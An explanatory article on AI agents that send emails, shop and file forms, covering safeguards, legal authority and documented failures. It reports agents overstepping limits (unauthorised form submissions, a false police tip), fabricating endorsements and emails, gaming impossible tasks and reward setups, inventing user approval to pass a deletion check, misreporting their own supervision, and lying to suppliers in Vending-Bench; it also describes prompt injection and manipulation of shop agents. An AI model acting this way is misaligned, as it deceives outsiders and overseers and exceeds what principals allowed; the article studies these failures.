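# AI agents that email, buy and file applications without human oversight

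## What is an outbound action, and why does it need its own safeguards?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools such as email, a web browser or a payment card to pursue a goal over many steps, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude AI models) says that an agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished the task or needs a person's input. Businesses and private users now let agents write to suppliers, answer customers, place orders and fill in official forms, sometimes with nobody reading what the agents send.

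The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The operator is whoever sets up and runs the agent. A baker who installs an agent on her own computer is both. If she instead subscribes to a software firm's purchasing assistant, she is the principal and the firm is the operator. An outsider is a person or organisation that the agent contacts but that neither runs nor uses it, such as a supplier, customer or official. An outbound action is anything the agent does that reaches an outsider, such as sending an email, making a call, placing an order, making a payment, posting publicly or submitting a form. Some outbound actions contain a commitment, which is a promise, order or agreement that an outsider may hold the principal to.

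Both "agent" and "principal" have other uses. In law, an agent is a person with authority to create legal relations between a principal and third parties, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains. Software is called an agent because of what it does, whether or not it has such authority. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it intends Claude to behave, counts Anthropic, operators and end users as "principals" because it deals with whose instructions and interests the model should weigh. A supplier who receives an order has the narrower question of who will pay for it.

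### The path of one email

Suppose the baker tells her agent to find 500 cake boxes for under €200, delivered by Friday. The operator's program sends the model this goal and a list of tools, with the inputs each one takes. An email tool might take a recipient, a subject and a body. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only produces a structured request, which the operator's code (or, for a few tools, Anthropic's servers) carries out.

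Suppose the model has found a packaging firm through a web search. It picks the email tool and fills the body field with a message asking for a price and a delivery date. At this point the email is only data in the operator's program. The program then passes the fields to a mail server, which sends the email, and returns "sent" to the model, which continues.

The supplier's reply reaches the model only when a tool reads the mailbox and the program adds the reply to the conversation. That conversation is the agent's working memory. At every step, the program sends the model the original goal, the model's earlier requests and the results so far. The model learns what happens in the outside world only from those results, so it cannot tell from "sent" whether anyone read the message. The conversation also now contains text from a stranger alongside the baker's instructions. If the supplier's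 email includes a line telling the agent to forward ten other messages, the model may treat it as an order. Security researchers call this weakness prompt injection.

Before the program executes the model's request to send an email, it can show the email to the baker and wait for her to accept it. The operator decides whether it does. Anthropic offers developers a ready-made component that executes each tool call as soon as the model makes it. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* tells developers who want human approval to write their own loop instead.

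### Five routes out

A dedicated email tool gives the operator the clearest view of what an agent is sending. The address and text arrive in labelled fields, so a program can check the recipient against an approved list, count the day's messages, or wait for a person to approve the message. *Claude can help manage your email inbox* (Egbon, 2026) describes a consumer version in which Claude can send, reply and forward from a user's Gmail account, and asks before sending unless the user turns that setting off.

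An agent can also send the same email by clicking and typing in a browser that is already logged into webmail. At least with Anthropic's browser tool, the operator's code still performs each click and keystroke and could stop any of them. But the code receives only a click at some point on a page, with nothing to mark it as the one that sends the email. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a button's label may not reveal that pressing it starts a formal procedure. Asking the user about every click would defeat the purpose of delegating, so they suggest pausing just before a submission that is hard to reverse and showing the user the change it would make. They also warn that stored logins can give access to systems the user never had in mind.

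Web forms have the same difficulty. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that testers told the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. The instruction worked only if the model correctly guessed which button was the last. A block in the operator's code on submissions to that site would not have depended on that guess.

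On a phone call, the other person hears the agent's words as it produces them. An operator can approve the number and purpose beforehand and can end the call, but can't review each sentence before it is spoken and still keep a conversation going. Card payments are easier to control because the agent can stop at the checkout, and the card issuer can refuse charges above a set limit even if the operator's software has failed.

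Taking the card away does not stop an agent from spending, though, because an email that reads "we accept your quote" may also commit its operator to a purchase. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a risk framework from Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university, treats "official communication" and "business transactions" as separate capabilities with separate risks. That separation is sensible for a checklist, but an operator who ticks only the communication box may overlook that the baker's agent can place an order by email alone.

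A few tools run without first pausing for the operator to check the action. Anthropic runs web search and page fetching on its own servers, and the operator's program is usually notified only afterward. The lack of a pause matters less here because these tools mainly read information, and an operator who is uneasy about them can leave them switched off.

### What separates an email from a file

Outbound actions often cannot be undone. Shi and DiFranzo observe that restoring yesterday's version of a code repository does not unsend a message sent since then. They argue that a request for approval that appears after payment or delivery "records consent too late". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, and many outbound actions can be reversed. For example, if a packaging firm accepts cancellations until noon, a customer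 can still cancel a mistaken order placed at nine.

Damage inside the principal's own files is not always repairable. Khoo and colleagues cite a coding tool from Replit that deleted a firm's database. Permanence alone therefore cannot distinguish outbound actions from internal ones, and it is more useful to ask who controls the remedy.

The baker can keep and restore backups without asking anybody, but she needs the supplier's agreement to cancel an order, on the supplier's terms, and she or her agent has to send another message to get it.

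Outbound actions also use other people's time or money. An agent can ask twenty firms for a quote with almost no effort from its user, but a clerk at each firm then has to price an order that at most one firm will win. Public offices can have the same problem. During tests in 2026, Anthropic's models filed 20 visa applications through a US government website, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Officials had not processed any of the applications when they were discovered, so the waste was small, but all 20 had entered a system meant for real travellers.

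Some messages save the recipient time. When Anthropic had Claude rate agents' actions on ten-point scales, automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and only 1.7 for risk. People who have agreed to a meeting generally want to be reminded of it. A message is a burden when its recipient has no use for it, and an agent writing to a stranger has little information for judging whether the message will be useful.

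Outsiders harmed by an agent's action may have no one to complain to. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Two clearly explained how to reverse or repair an action, and one gave affected people a clear way to challenge an action. One person did most of the rating, the sample was not representative, and companies may have procedures they do not publish. The finding still fits the case of a customer whose booking has changed and who has no way to learn that an agent changed it.

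Finally, outsiders may treat what an agent sends as the principal's word. A wrong figure in the baker's spreadsheet binds nobody, but if it goes out in an email from the bakery's address, a supplier may start cutting cardboard. The law supports that reliance when the agent is human. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a third party need not verify an agent's authority, since trade through agents would almost vanish if principals could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that a principal's own words or conduct can also create what lawyers call ostensible authority, if they lead a third party to reasonably believe that the agent may act. How far these rules apply to software is a separate question.

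Some outbound messages don't appear to speak for a particular principal. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website and left the name and contact fields blank, so no reader could have taken it for the word of any particular principal. Similarly, a supplier who reads "subject to the owner's confirmation" has been warned that the owner has not yet agreed and that work should not start.

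### Four kinds of failure

The Philadelphia tip failed because its content was false. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Search Engine Journal reports that the tip's sender claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, but the page described no suspect. Anthropic interprets the transcript as the model producing sample content, not trying to deceive. That makes little difference to the police. A false statement or document that an agent presents as fact is a fabrication, whether or not anyone can say the agent meant to mislead.

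Unwanted contact is a different failure, which can happen even when every word of the message is true. The baker's agent might write politely and accurately to forty packaging firms, then contact all forty again the next morning.

An agent can also make a commitment that nobody authorised. Suppose it accepts a quote for 5,000 boxes because the unit price is lower. Nothing in the email is false, but the decision belonged to the baker. Khoo and colleagues list two versions of this problem in their risk register: promises that exceed what the organisation intends or can deliver, and transactions outside its approved limits.

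The last failure is acting under another person's identity. A workplace agent may send a message in the name of an employee who has never seen it. Khoo and colleagues have an entry for misrepresented authorship, but it concerns whether recipients know that a machine wrote the text. An email can be labeled as machine-written and still carry the signature of a purchasing manager who had no part in it.

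These failures need separate treatment because a control that catches one can miss the others. A spending limit would not have stopped the Philadelphia tip. A list of approved suppliers keeps the agent from pestering strangers, but not from telling an approved supplier about a rival offer that does not exist. A fact-checker would not flag the order for 5,000 boxes. Unwanted contact is especially easy to overlook. For example, the Singapore register's section on official communication covers authorship and inaccurate promises, but has no entry for a truthful message to someone who never wanted it.

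### Harmless messages and missing authority

An agent may lack the authority to send something even if sending it harms nobody. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, though Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. In one case, an unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

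Such cases are worth counting because an agent's authority depends on what the principal allowed before it acted, while the harm depends on what happens afterwards, and much of that is luck or somebody else's precaution. The Philadelphia tip did little damage because it was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it to the police, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports. The operator had no control over the spam filter, and with a weaker one the same tip could have sent detectives looking for a person who does not exist.

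Harmless breaches also tend to stay hidden because nobody complains. The model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police didn't know about it until the company told them. An operator who tracked only complaints would have missed it.

Applied too strictly, this standard would make agents useless, because no principal can list every permitted step. Anthropic concedes that an agent that stops at each unlisted step loses most of the autonomy that makes it worth having. The law of human agency addresses this problem by recognising implied authority as well as express authority. By asking for boxes, the baker has implicitly allowed the agent to email suppliers for prices, but not to sign a year's contract.

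The Philadelphia case lies between those two. The model's instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms, so on a literal reading it broke no rule. But permission to try out tasks on web pages does not plausibly include giving evidence about a killing. The case of the model that Anthropic's testers had told to stop before the final submission is simpler. It crossed an explicit limit, and would have done so even if every field had been correct and the office had wanted the form.

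## Why do agents send false statements to strangers?

In autumn 2025, a group of AI agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks, and most of the emails contained errors or made-up claims. The agents were part of the AI Village, a long-running public experiment with models from several developers. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and email account. They share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals, which the organisers change from time to time. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky compared the emails with the agents' saved notes and their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

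Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5, all Anthropic models, wrote the emails. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. Tekofsky's post at first said that the agents "sent" about 300 emails, and now says that they "attempted to send" them. The corrected wording means that fewer people could have been misled. It doesn't show that the agents were more careful, since they fabricated the addresses too, and the other emails would have been delivered if they had looked up real ones. The organisers have since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

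### How a refusal became an endorsement

The Claude agents emailed charities as part of a goal to reduce global poverty as much as they could. They were promoting an online tool, built by Claude Opus 4.1, that checks which benefits a person is eligible for. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered. Two of its representatives replied separately, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Sonnet 4.5, and both turned the agents down.

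Opus 4.1 read Heifer's reply as a refusal. Sonnet 4.5 also recorded that Heifer had declined, but added in its chain of thought that the polite answer "shows they read and reviewed our tool". According to Tekofsky, Heifer had written only that it could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but "validated" it, and that this gave them "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product.

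The claim grew over tens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable. It told GiveDirectly, another charity, that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, but o3, an OpenAI model in the Village, had run that test. Another email attributed the test to a senior director. Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool and claimed that one or two other charities were about to start using it. Sonnet 3.7, which until then had seemed to Tekofsky the most truthful agent, wrote that Heifer had praised the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes. Even Opus 4.1, which had understood its own refusal, eventually wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

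Most of these changes are small. A charity that replied must have read the email, one that read the email may have looked at the tool, and one that looked at the tool and answered politely might be said to have reviewed it. Someone who compared each email only with the previous one could miss the problem, but it is obvious when one of the later emails is compared with Heifer's reply.

The emails gave GiveDirectly a false reference for a product and attached Heifer's name to an endorsement that Heifer had refused to give. Heifer could not have known this unless a recipient asked.

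### The puzzle game

In their other batch of emails, the agents promoted a word game to games journalists and podcast hosts. Their goal was to create a popular daily puzzle like Wordle, and they had built a copy of Connections, a *New York Times* game in which players sort words into groups.

This time most of the agents began accurately and started inventing claims after roughly five to ten emails, with no misread reply to repeat to one another. Sonnet 4.5 invented claims from the outset, telling the maker of a video channel that it had been following the channel "for years". Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations across the country had deployed the game, and Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using it in class. Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and figures for how many people were playing.

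Tekofsky checked Sonnet 3.7's chain of thought from before it produced those figures and found only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". That reads like an item in an outline for a promotional email, which usually includes such numbers, and the model then made them up.

Two models from other developers also sent emails, though only seven each. GPT-5, from OpenAI, repeated the Heifer claim and made up endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google, wrote seven truthful emails, and Tekofsky tentatively calls it the most honest agent in the Village. Seven emails are weak evidence for that. If each email independently had a 20% chance of containing a falsehood, all seven would still be truthful about 21% of the time. The Claude agents also tended to go wrong only after five to ten emails, so Gemini may have stopped too early to do the same. Gemini also regularly blamed software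 bugs for failures caused by its own mistakes in pressing buttons.

### The email that did not exist

The Village shows what agents did in the real world, but nobody controlled the conditions. Anthropic ran a more controlled test for the system card (the developer's published report on its tests of a new model) of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The testers gave the model a simulated computer with a screen, mouse and keyboard, and altered it so that the task was impossible, to see whether the model would report the obstacle or get around it without asking.

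In one task, the user asked Opus 4.6 to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox. The model sometimes wrote an email with made-up details and sent it. In another task, the user asked it to label an issue in a software repository that didn't exist, and the model created both the repository and the issue. When the testers added instructions discouraging such workarounds, Opus 4.6 still used them, though earlier models given the same instructions had not.

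Suppose the baker tells her agent to forward the supplier's delivery confirmation to a customer, but the supplier never sent one. An agent that behaved like Opus 4.6 in the test might make one up and send it. The customer would see what looks like a message from the supplier, with a date and perhaps a reference number. This is worse than an exaggerated sales pitch, because people assume a forwarded email is a copy of a real one and have little reason to doubt it.

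Two weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, reported results from the same test. With no special instructions, Sonnet 4.6 took unapproved workarounds substantially more often than earlier models, and it too occasionally wrote and sent the missing email. But an instruction against over-eager behaviour easily reduced the problem. An operator who found that such an instruction worked on Sonnet 4.6 could not have relied on it after switching to Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic released both models in the same month and trained them by similar methods.

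Anthropic published combined rates for all kinds of workarounds, so it's unclear how often either model made up an email. The messages also never left the simulated computer. The test still shows that a commercial model from early 2026 would make up an email without another agent misleading it or a long history of notes.

### What the cards of late 2026 report

Newer models do better on the measures that Anthropic tracks. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, compares how often models lied about their own work. An automated classifier flagged training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks the models shared, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The true rates are probably higher because the classifier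 flags only clear-cut cases, but the fall to less than a third of Opus 4.6's rate is substantial.

The company also ran about 4,100 simulated sessions in which one Claude model tried to provoke bad behaviour and another scored the results. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to misrepresent files and earlier messages, or to claim it had finished a task when it hadn't.

These measures mostly concern what a model tells its user. All eight of the card's dishonesty scores are listed under misleading users. An agent that wrote to GiveDirectly about Heifer's supposed endorsement, and then reported "I emailed GiveDirectly", would have described its work correctly, so the classifier would have had nothing to flag. A separate score covers unauthorised contact with third parties, but a false statement in an authorised email would not count towards it.

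The Village agents also misreported their own work. Sonnet 3.7 once announced that it had sent outreach emails and set up landing pages for its online shop, but a fan wrote in to point out that none of this had happened. Reducing that kind of error may well also reduce false statements in emails, but nobody has shown that it does.

Anthropic also acknowledges that relatively few of its simulated sessions involve several agents, and that few are very long. The Heifer story required both several agents that trusted one another's messages and enough emails for the claim to grow.

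Anthropic's monitoring of real use inside the company also found some fabrications. In one case, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 passed it by inventing a quotation in which the user approved. In another, the model was supposed to count alerts that no human had responded to. It reported that a user, whose name it made up, had praised it, and it reset the counter. Anthropic puts such behaviour at well under 0.01% of the model responses it monitored. That is rare, but a busy agent produces many responses in a day, and a single invented sentence was enough to pass the deletion check.

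Progress has been uneven. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also made slightly more false factual claims than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, even though it was more accurate overall. This can happen when a model abstains from fewer questions. For a supplier reading an agent's email, whether the agent admits uncertainty may matter more than its average accuracy.

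The test results also may not fully carry over to real use. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the November models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, saying that the lack of failures in some area of its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

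### Where the false statements come from

Several mechanisms could produce false emails, and the evidence for them differs in strength.

One explanation is that an agent's notes can contain both a claim and its refutation. Agents that run for weeks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so each keeps a file of notes that the program adds to every prompt. When Tekofsky checked Opus 4.1's notes, they contained both Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof and Opus 4.1's own record of the refusal. The model therefore had the truth in its prompt each time it wrote to a charity. Tekofsky calls this "doublethink" and suggests that the models hold contradictory beliefs without noticing.

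The agent may have used the wrong note because a promotional email has a natural place for an endorsement but not for a refusal, and no step in the process makes the agent compare the two notes before it writes. This is a guess based on one agent's file. Nobody removed the claim from the notes and ran the agent again to see whether the false emails stopped. The guess also doesn't explain the game emails, where there was no true note about healthcare organisations to contradict a false one.

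Agents can also pick up false claims from one another. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents in a chat that Heifer had validated the tool, but didn't attach Heifer's reply. Opus 4.1 had no particular reason to expect a mistake. Sonnet 4.6 was similarly credulous in Anthropic's coding tests. It sometimes accepted a file of notes titled as a bug investigation, even though the conclusions were nonsensical and it could have checked the code itself. The test didn't involve emails, but it shows a model trusting a written claim that the testers knew was wrong.

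Inheritance explains how falsehoods spread better than it explains how they start. The false statements in the game emails weren't copied from a colleague. But an agent can also inherit wording from its own earlier emails. If the sixth email loosely mentions teachers who might like the game, and the agent uses that email as the model for the seventh, its emails may soon claim that teachers are already playing it. This would fit the delay of five to ten emails. So would a simpler explanation, that an agent that gets no replies makes its pitch stronger each time. The published examples don't settle which is right.

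Placeholders are a third source of error, though the evidence concerns mainly one model, o3. When o3 got stuck setting up a Twitter account, it proposed a made-up name and password so that it could continue. The program shortens an agent's notes as they grow, which can remove the remark that a name is made up. Tekofsky suspected that o3 later took such placeholders for facts. She found that it invented placeholder data and later treated it as real far more often than the other agents did. When o3 was asked to create a personal website and its notes were empty, it produced a complete fictional person called Alex Doe.

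This habit can't explain the charity emails, because o3 sent none of them and the Claude agents don't share it. It could still cause trouble in ordinary business. The baker's agent might enter a made-up phone number in a draft order so that the form accepts it, lose the note that the number is made up, and later give the number to a driver who needs directions.

The best-supported explanation is pressure to finish the task, meaning a situation in which the goal calls for something that doesn't exist and producing a substitute looks more like success than stopping does. The missing-email test isolates this situation, since the missing email was the only thing wrong. Anthropic also reviewed several hundred thousand records of Opus 4.6's training and found, among other problems, made-up stock prices and claims to have used tools that the model had never called. Hallucinations were especially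 likely when a simulated user seemed to expect that the model could see some input that was missing.

Anthropic gave its models programming problems that were impossible to solve honestly, and counted how often they cheated instead of giving up. Opus 4.6 cheated on 50% of the problems and Sonnet 4.5 on 53%. When the testers added a request not to cheat and to tell the user if the task was unreasonable, the rates fell to 23% and 20%. The request both forbade cheating and gave the models an acceptable way to fail, so the test doesn't show which of these reduced the cheating.

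Training may be part of the cause. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some practice tasks gave the model a login page but no password. The model could earn the reward by guessing a common password, but not by stopping. When Anthropic tested its models on other tasks with a login page, every model tried to get credentials every time. The company then reviewed all its computer-use tasks and found that around half either rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. It has removed those tasks from later training runs until it can improve them. Although guessing a password is different from inventing an email, in both cases the model works around something missing when it should have asked the user for it.

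The Village goals were also hard to reach honestly. In an honest email about the puzzle game, the agents would have had to say that it was new and that they knew of no schools or hospitals using it. But the goal was a popular game, and journalists like to hear that readers already care about something. The other mechanisms probably made matters worse in the Heifer case, where the first falsehood came from a misreading and spread through the group chat. Of the four mechanisms, though, only pressure to finish fits both batches of emails and the controlled test.

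### Whether to call it lying

Tekofsky writes of self-serving falsehoods in the Village rather than lies, and leaves the question of intent to the reader. The organisers had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each and had found no case where an agent wrote in its chain of thought that it intended to lie and then did so. She notes that models have done this in experiments elsewhere, though rarely.

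On the usual definition, a liar says something he believes to be false in order to make someone else believe it. The emails fit the second half well enough, since they were meant to persuade. It's harder to tell whether Opus 4.1 believed that what it wrote was false. Its prompt contained a record of Heifer's refusal when it wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool, and a person with that record in their notes would find it hard to claim they didn't know. But a person reads their own notes as a connected whole, and it's not clear that a model does.

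One reason to suspect that the agents meant to deceive is that nearly all the examples made the tool look better than it was, while random confusion should sometimes have made it look worse. o3, which at one point led the Village agents in organising an event, also made a false statement in its own favour. When users pushed for a vote on whether it should stay in charge, o3 announced that it had won without checking. Sonnet 3.7 counted the votes and found 9 of the 13 were against o3. But promotional emails written by people are also full of happy customers and growing numbers, so a model that imitates them will invent flattering claims whether or not it aims to deceive.

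Searching an agent's written reasoning for admissions that it knew a statement was false can also miss cases, because a model doesn't have to write down everything that influences its output. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.1, rather than the text the model wrote, one of the problems it found was "knowing fabrication", which it had also seen in earlier models. That finding can't be applied directly to the Village agents of 2025.

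One incident from the same card includes reasoning that comes close to an admission of intent to deceive. Fable 5.1 tried to have a second agent, which it had started, post a code review under the user's name. The second agent refused because it had no direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 wrote in its reasoning that a message from a fellow agent doesn't count as consent, but that an instruction placed in the opening prompt might pass for the user's own. It then started another agent with a message that falsely named the user as the sender and said the user had personally written the review and its comments. The user had written neither, and had only said "post". An automatic safeguard blocked the command.

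"Lie" seems the best word for that message, even though it was meant to fool only another AI model and the aim was to carry out the user's request. Anthropic also uses the word, and calls its classifier for false reports "lying about its own work". So the Village emails and this message probably belong in different categories, and a single verdict on whether agents lie would be wrong about one of them.

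A false email is a fabrication whether or not the agent intended it, but intent affects how the operator can fix the problem. If an agent repeats a colleague's mistake in good faith, attaching the original document to every claim in the notes helps. This is less likely to help when a model already has the truth in its prompt and writes something else, as Opus 4.1 did with Heifer's refusal. A person or another program then has to check the email against the evidence before it goes out.

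## What goes wrong when an agent buys, sells and negotiates?

The charities that the AI Village agents emailed could delete the messages and lose only a minute. But an agent that runs a shop quotes prices, takes payment and orders goods, and the people it deals with can profit from its mistakes. Much of the public evidence about such agents comes from Andon Labs, a startup that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023. It has put AI models in charge of office vending machines, a simulated business and, since April 2026, a shop on a San Francisco street.

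### A fridge in an office

In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for paying. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the instructions told the model that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The staff called the agent Claudius.

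Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The customers were real people spending real money. Claudius also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and asking for help with restocking, but the tool couldn't send real email. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the model, so no outside supplier received anything Claudius wrote.

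Claudius lost money, mostly by being too generous. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the metal cost. Buying a large batch of cubes, which it then sold below cost, caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop the codes, but within days it was offering them again. It also missed an easy profit by saying only that it would keep the request in mind when someone offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15 per six cans.

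Claudius could also have cost customers money, because for a time it told them to pay into an account on the payment app Venmo that it had made up. Anthropic also reports that on 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home in the cartoon *The Simpsons*.

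The next morning the agent promised to deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its threat to change restocking firms would have mattered more in ordinary trade, though the blazer got more attention, because a real firm might have lost a customer over a conversation that never took place. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

### A checklist, a chief executive and a newsroom

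Anthropic and Andon Labs then gave the shop newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, along with better tools. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, look up suppliers' prices in a browser, and collect a customer's money before ordering. It still couldn't pay for anything itself, so it had to ask a person before every purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

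A follow-up report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), lists a simple procedure among the most effective changes. Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its price quotes rose, its delivery estimates got longer, and both became more realistic. The models and tools also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the procedure alone.

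Adding a manager helped less. A second agent, which the staff named Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash denied more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic points out that both gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had the same blind spots. A third agent, which only designed and sold custom merchandise, was more useful, probably because it took over a separate job from Claudius.

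The two agents also nearly made an illegal contract. An engineer asked whether the shop would agree in autumn on a price for onions it would buy in January. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. A 1958 US law bans this kind of contract for onions. Another employee mentioned the law and Cash cancelled the plan. Separately, after a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered a staff member work as a security officer at $10 an hour. That was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. A bystander stopped this too, but most shops can't count on customers to point out legal problems.

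Anthropic next handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had no reason to protect it. Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that the reporters manipulated it into giving away its whole stock. The version with a chief executive, Cash, did no better. According to the *Journal*, the agents received an official-looking document saying that a board had suspended Cash's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Cash accepted it after discussing it with Claudius, and the shop made everything free again.

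Claudius and Cash had no independent way to check what the board had decided. A stronger model might have been less likely to accept the document, but a record of who held which powers, which customers couldn't change, would have given even a weak model a reliable way to check it.

### What kept the losses small

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) says none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the staff regularly stepped in.

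In the worst deal, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a promotion that sold everything for $1, including special orders. It agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. When someone asked whether it could afford the promotion, the agent calculated that the goods would cost about $493,000 and bring in $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

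In another case, people created Slack profiles that looked identical to an Andon Labs employee's. The agent saw only users' names, so it couldn't tell the profiles apart, and it agreed to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person still had to complete every purchase. People also reviewed at least some outgoing email. A customer who pretended to have a budget of $1 million asked an agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describing the vending business as a "B2B services company" with a client ready to license the university's research. A reviewer stopped the email.

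Most of Andon Labs' other oversight finds problems without preventing them. Staff read almost all of the agents' conversations with customers. Other AI models read the agents' output as it appears and report obvious misconduct, but to save money they see only short, overlapping stretches of it. Andon Labs acknowledges that these models often can't tell whether a statement is true. A reasoning model occasionally reads the exported logs in much longer stretches. The agents get a daily message asking them to reflect on their goals. They also get a notebook that they are told nobody else can read, but Andon Labs reads it.

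The short stretches would do little to prevent a claim like the Heifer endorsement, which grew a little with each email. The later review of the logs is more likely to catch such a claim, but only after the emails have gone out.

The report also describes agents making up controls on their own work. An agent running on GPT-5 described a nonexistent tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart and then waited for a person to press the order button. It named the tool, listed its inputs, and didn't admit to making it up even when Backlund threatened to shut the agent down. When Petersson asked a smaller OpenAI model who made sure that prices were fair, it made up a pricing team with a compliance officer. It also produced a safety inspection report that found no fire hazards. An operator checking on an agent would hope to hear these answers, so asking the agent is a bad way to find out how it is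 supervised.

### A simulated year of trade

Nobody can replay a real fridge's history with a different model, so Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation of a vending business. In the second version, according to the research group Epoch AI, the model manages stock, prices, fees and negotiations with suppliers for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries come late or fail, and customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In a separate mode, the Arena, several models run competing machines in one market and can email one another.

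The model's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance. The suppliers and customers are simulated, so the lies and broken promises in these tests harmed no real person or firm.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a Vending-Bench record by turning $500 into $8,017, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with $5,478. Some of its methods would get a human trader into trouble. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar, then reasoned that "every dollar matters" and kept the money. Inc. quotes Andon Labs as saying the model also colluded on prices and lied to suppliers about exclusivity. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds that it made up competitors' prices when negotiating.

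These false statements gave the model a direct advantage, unlike most of those in the AI Village. A supplier that believes a rival is cheaper may lower its price, and a customer promised a refund may stop writing.

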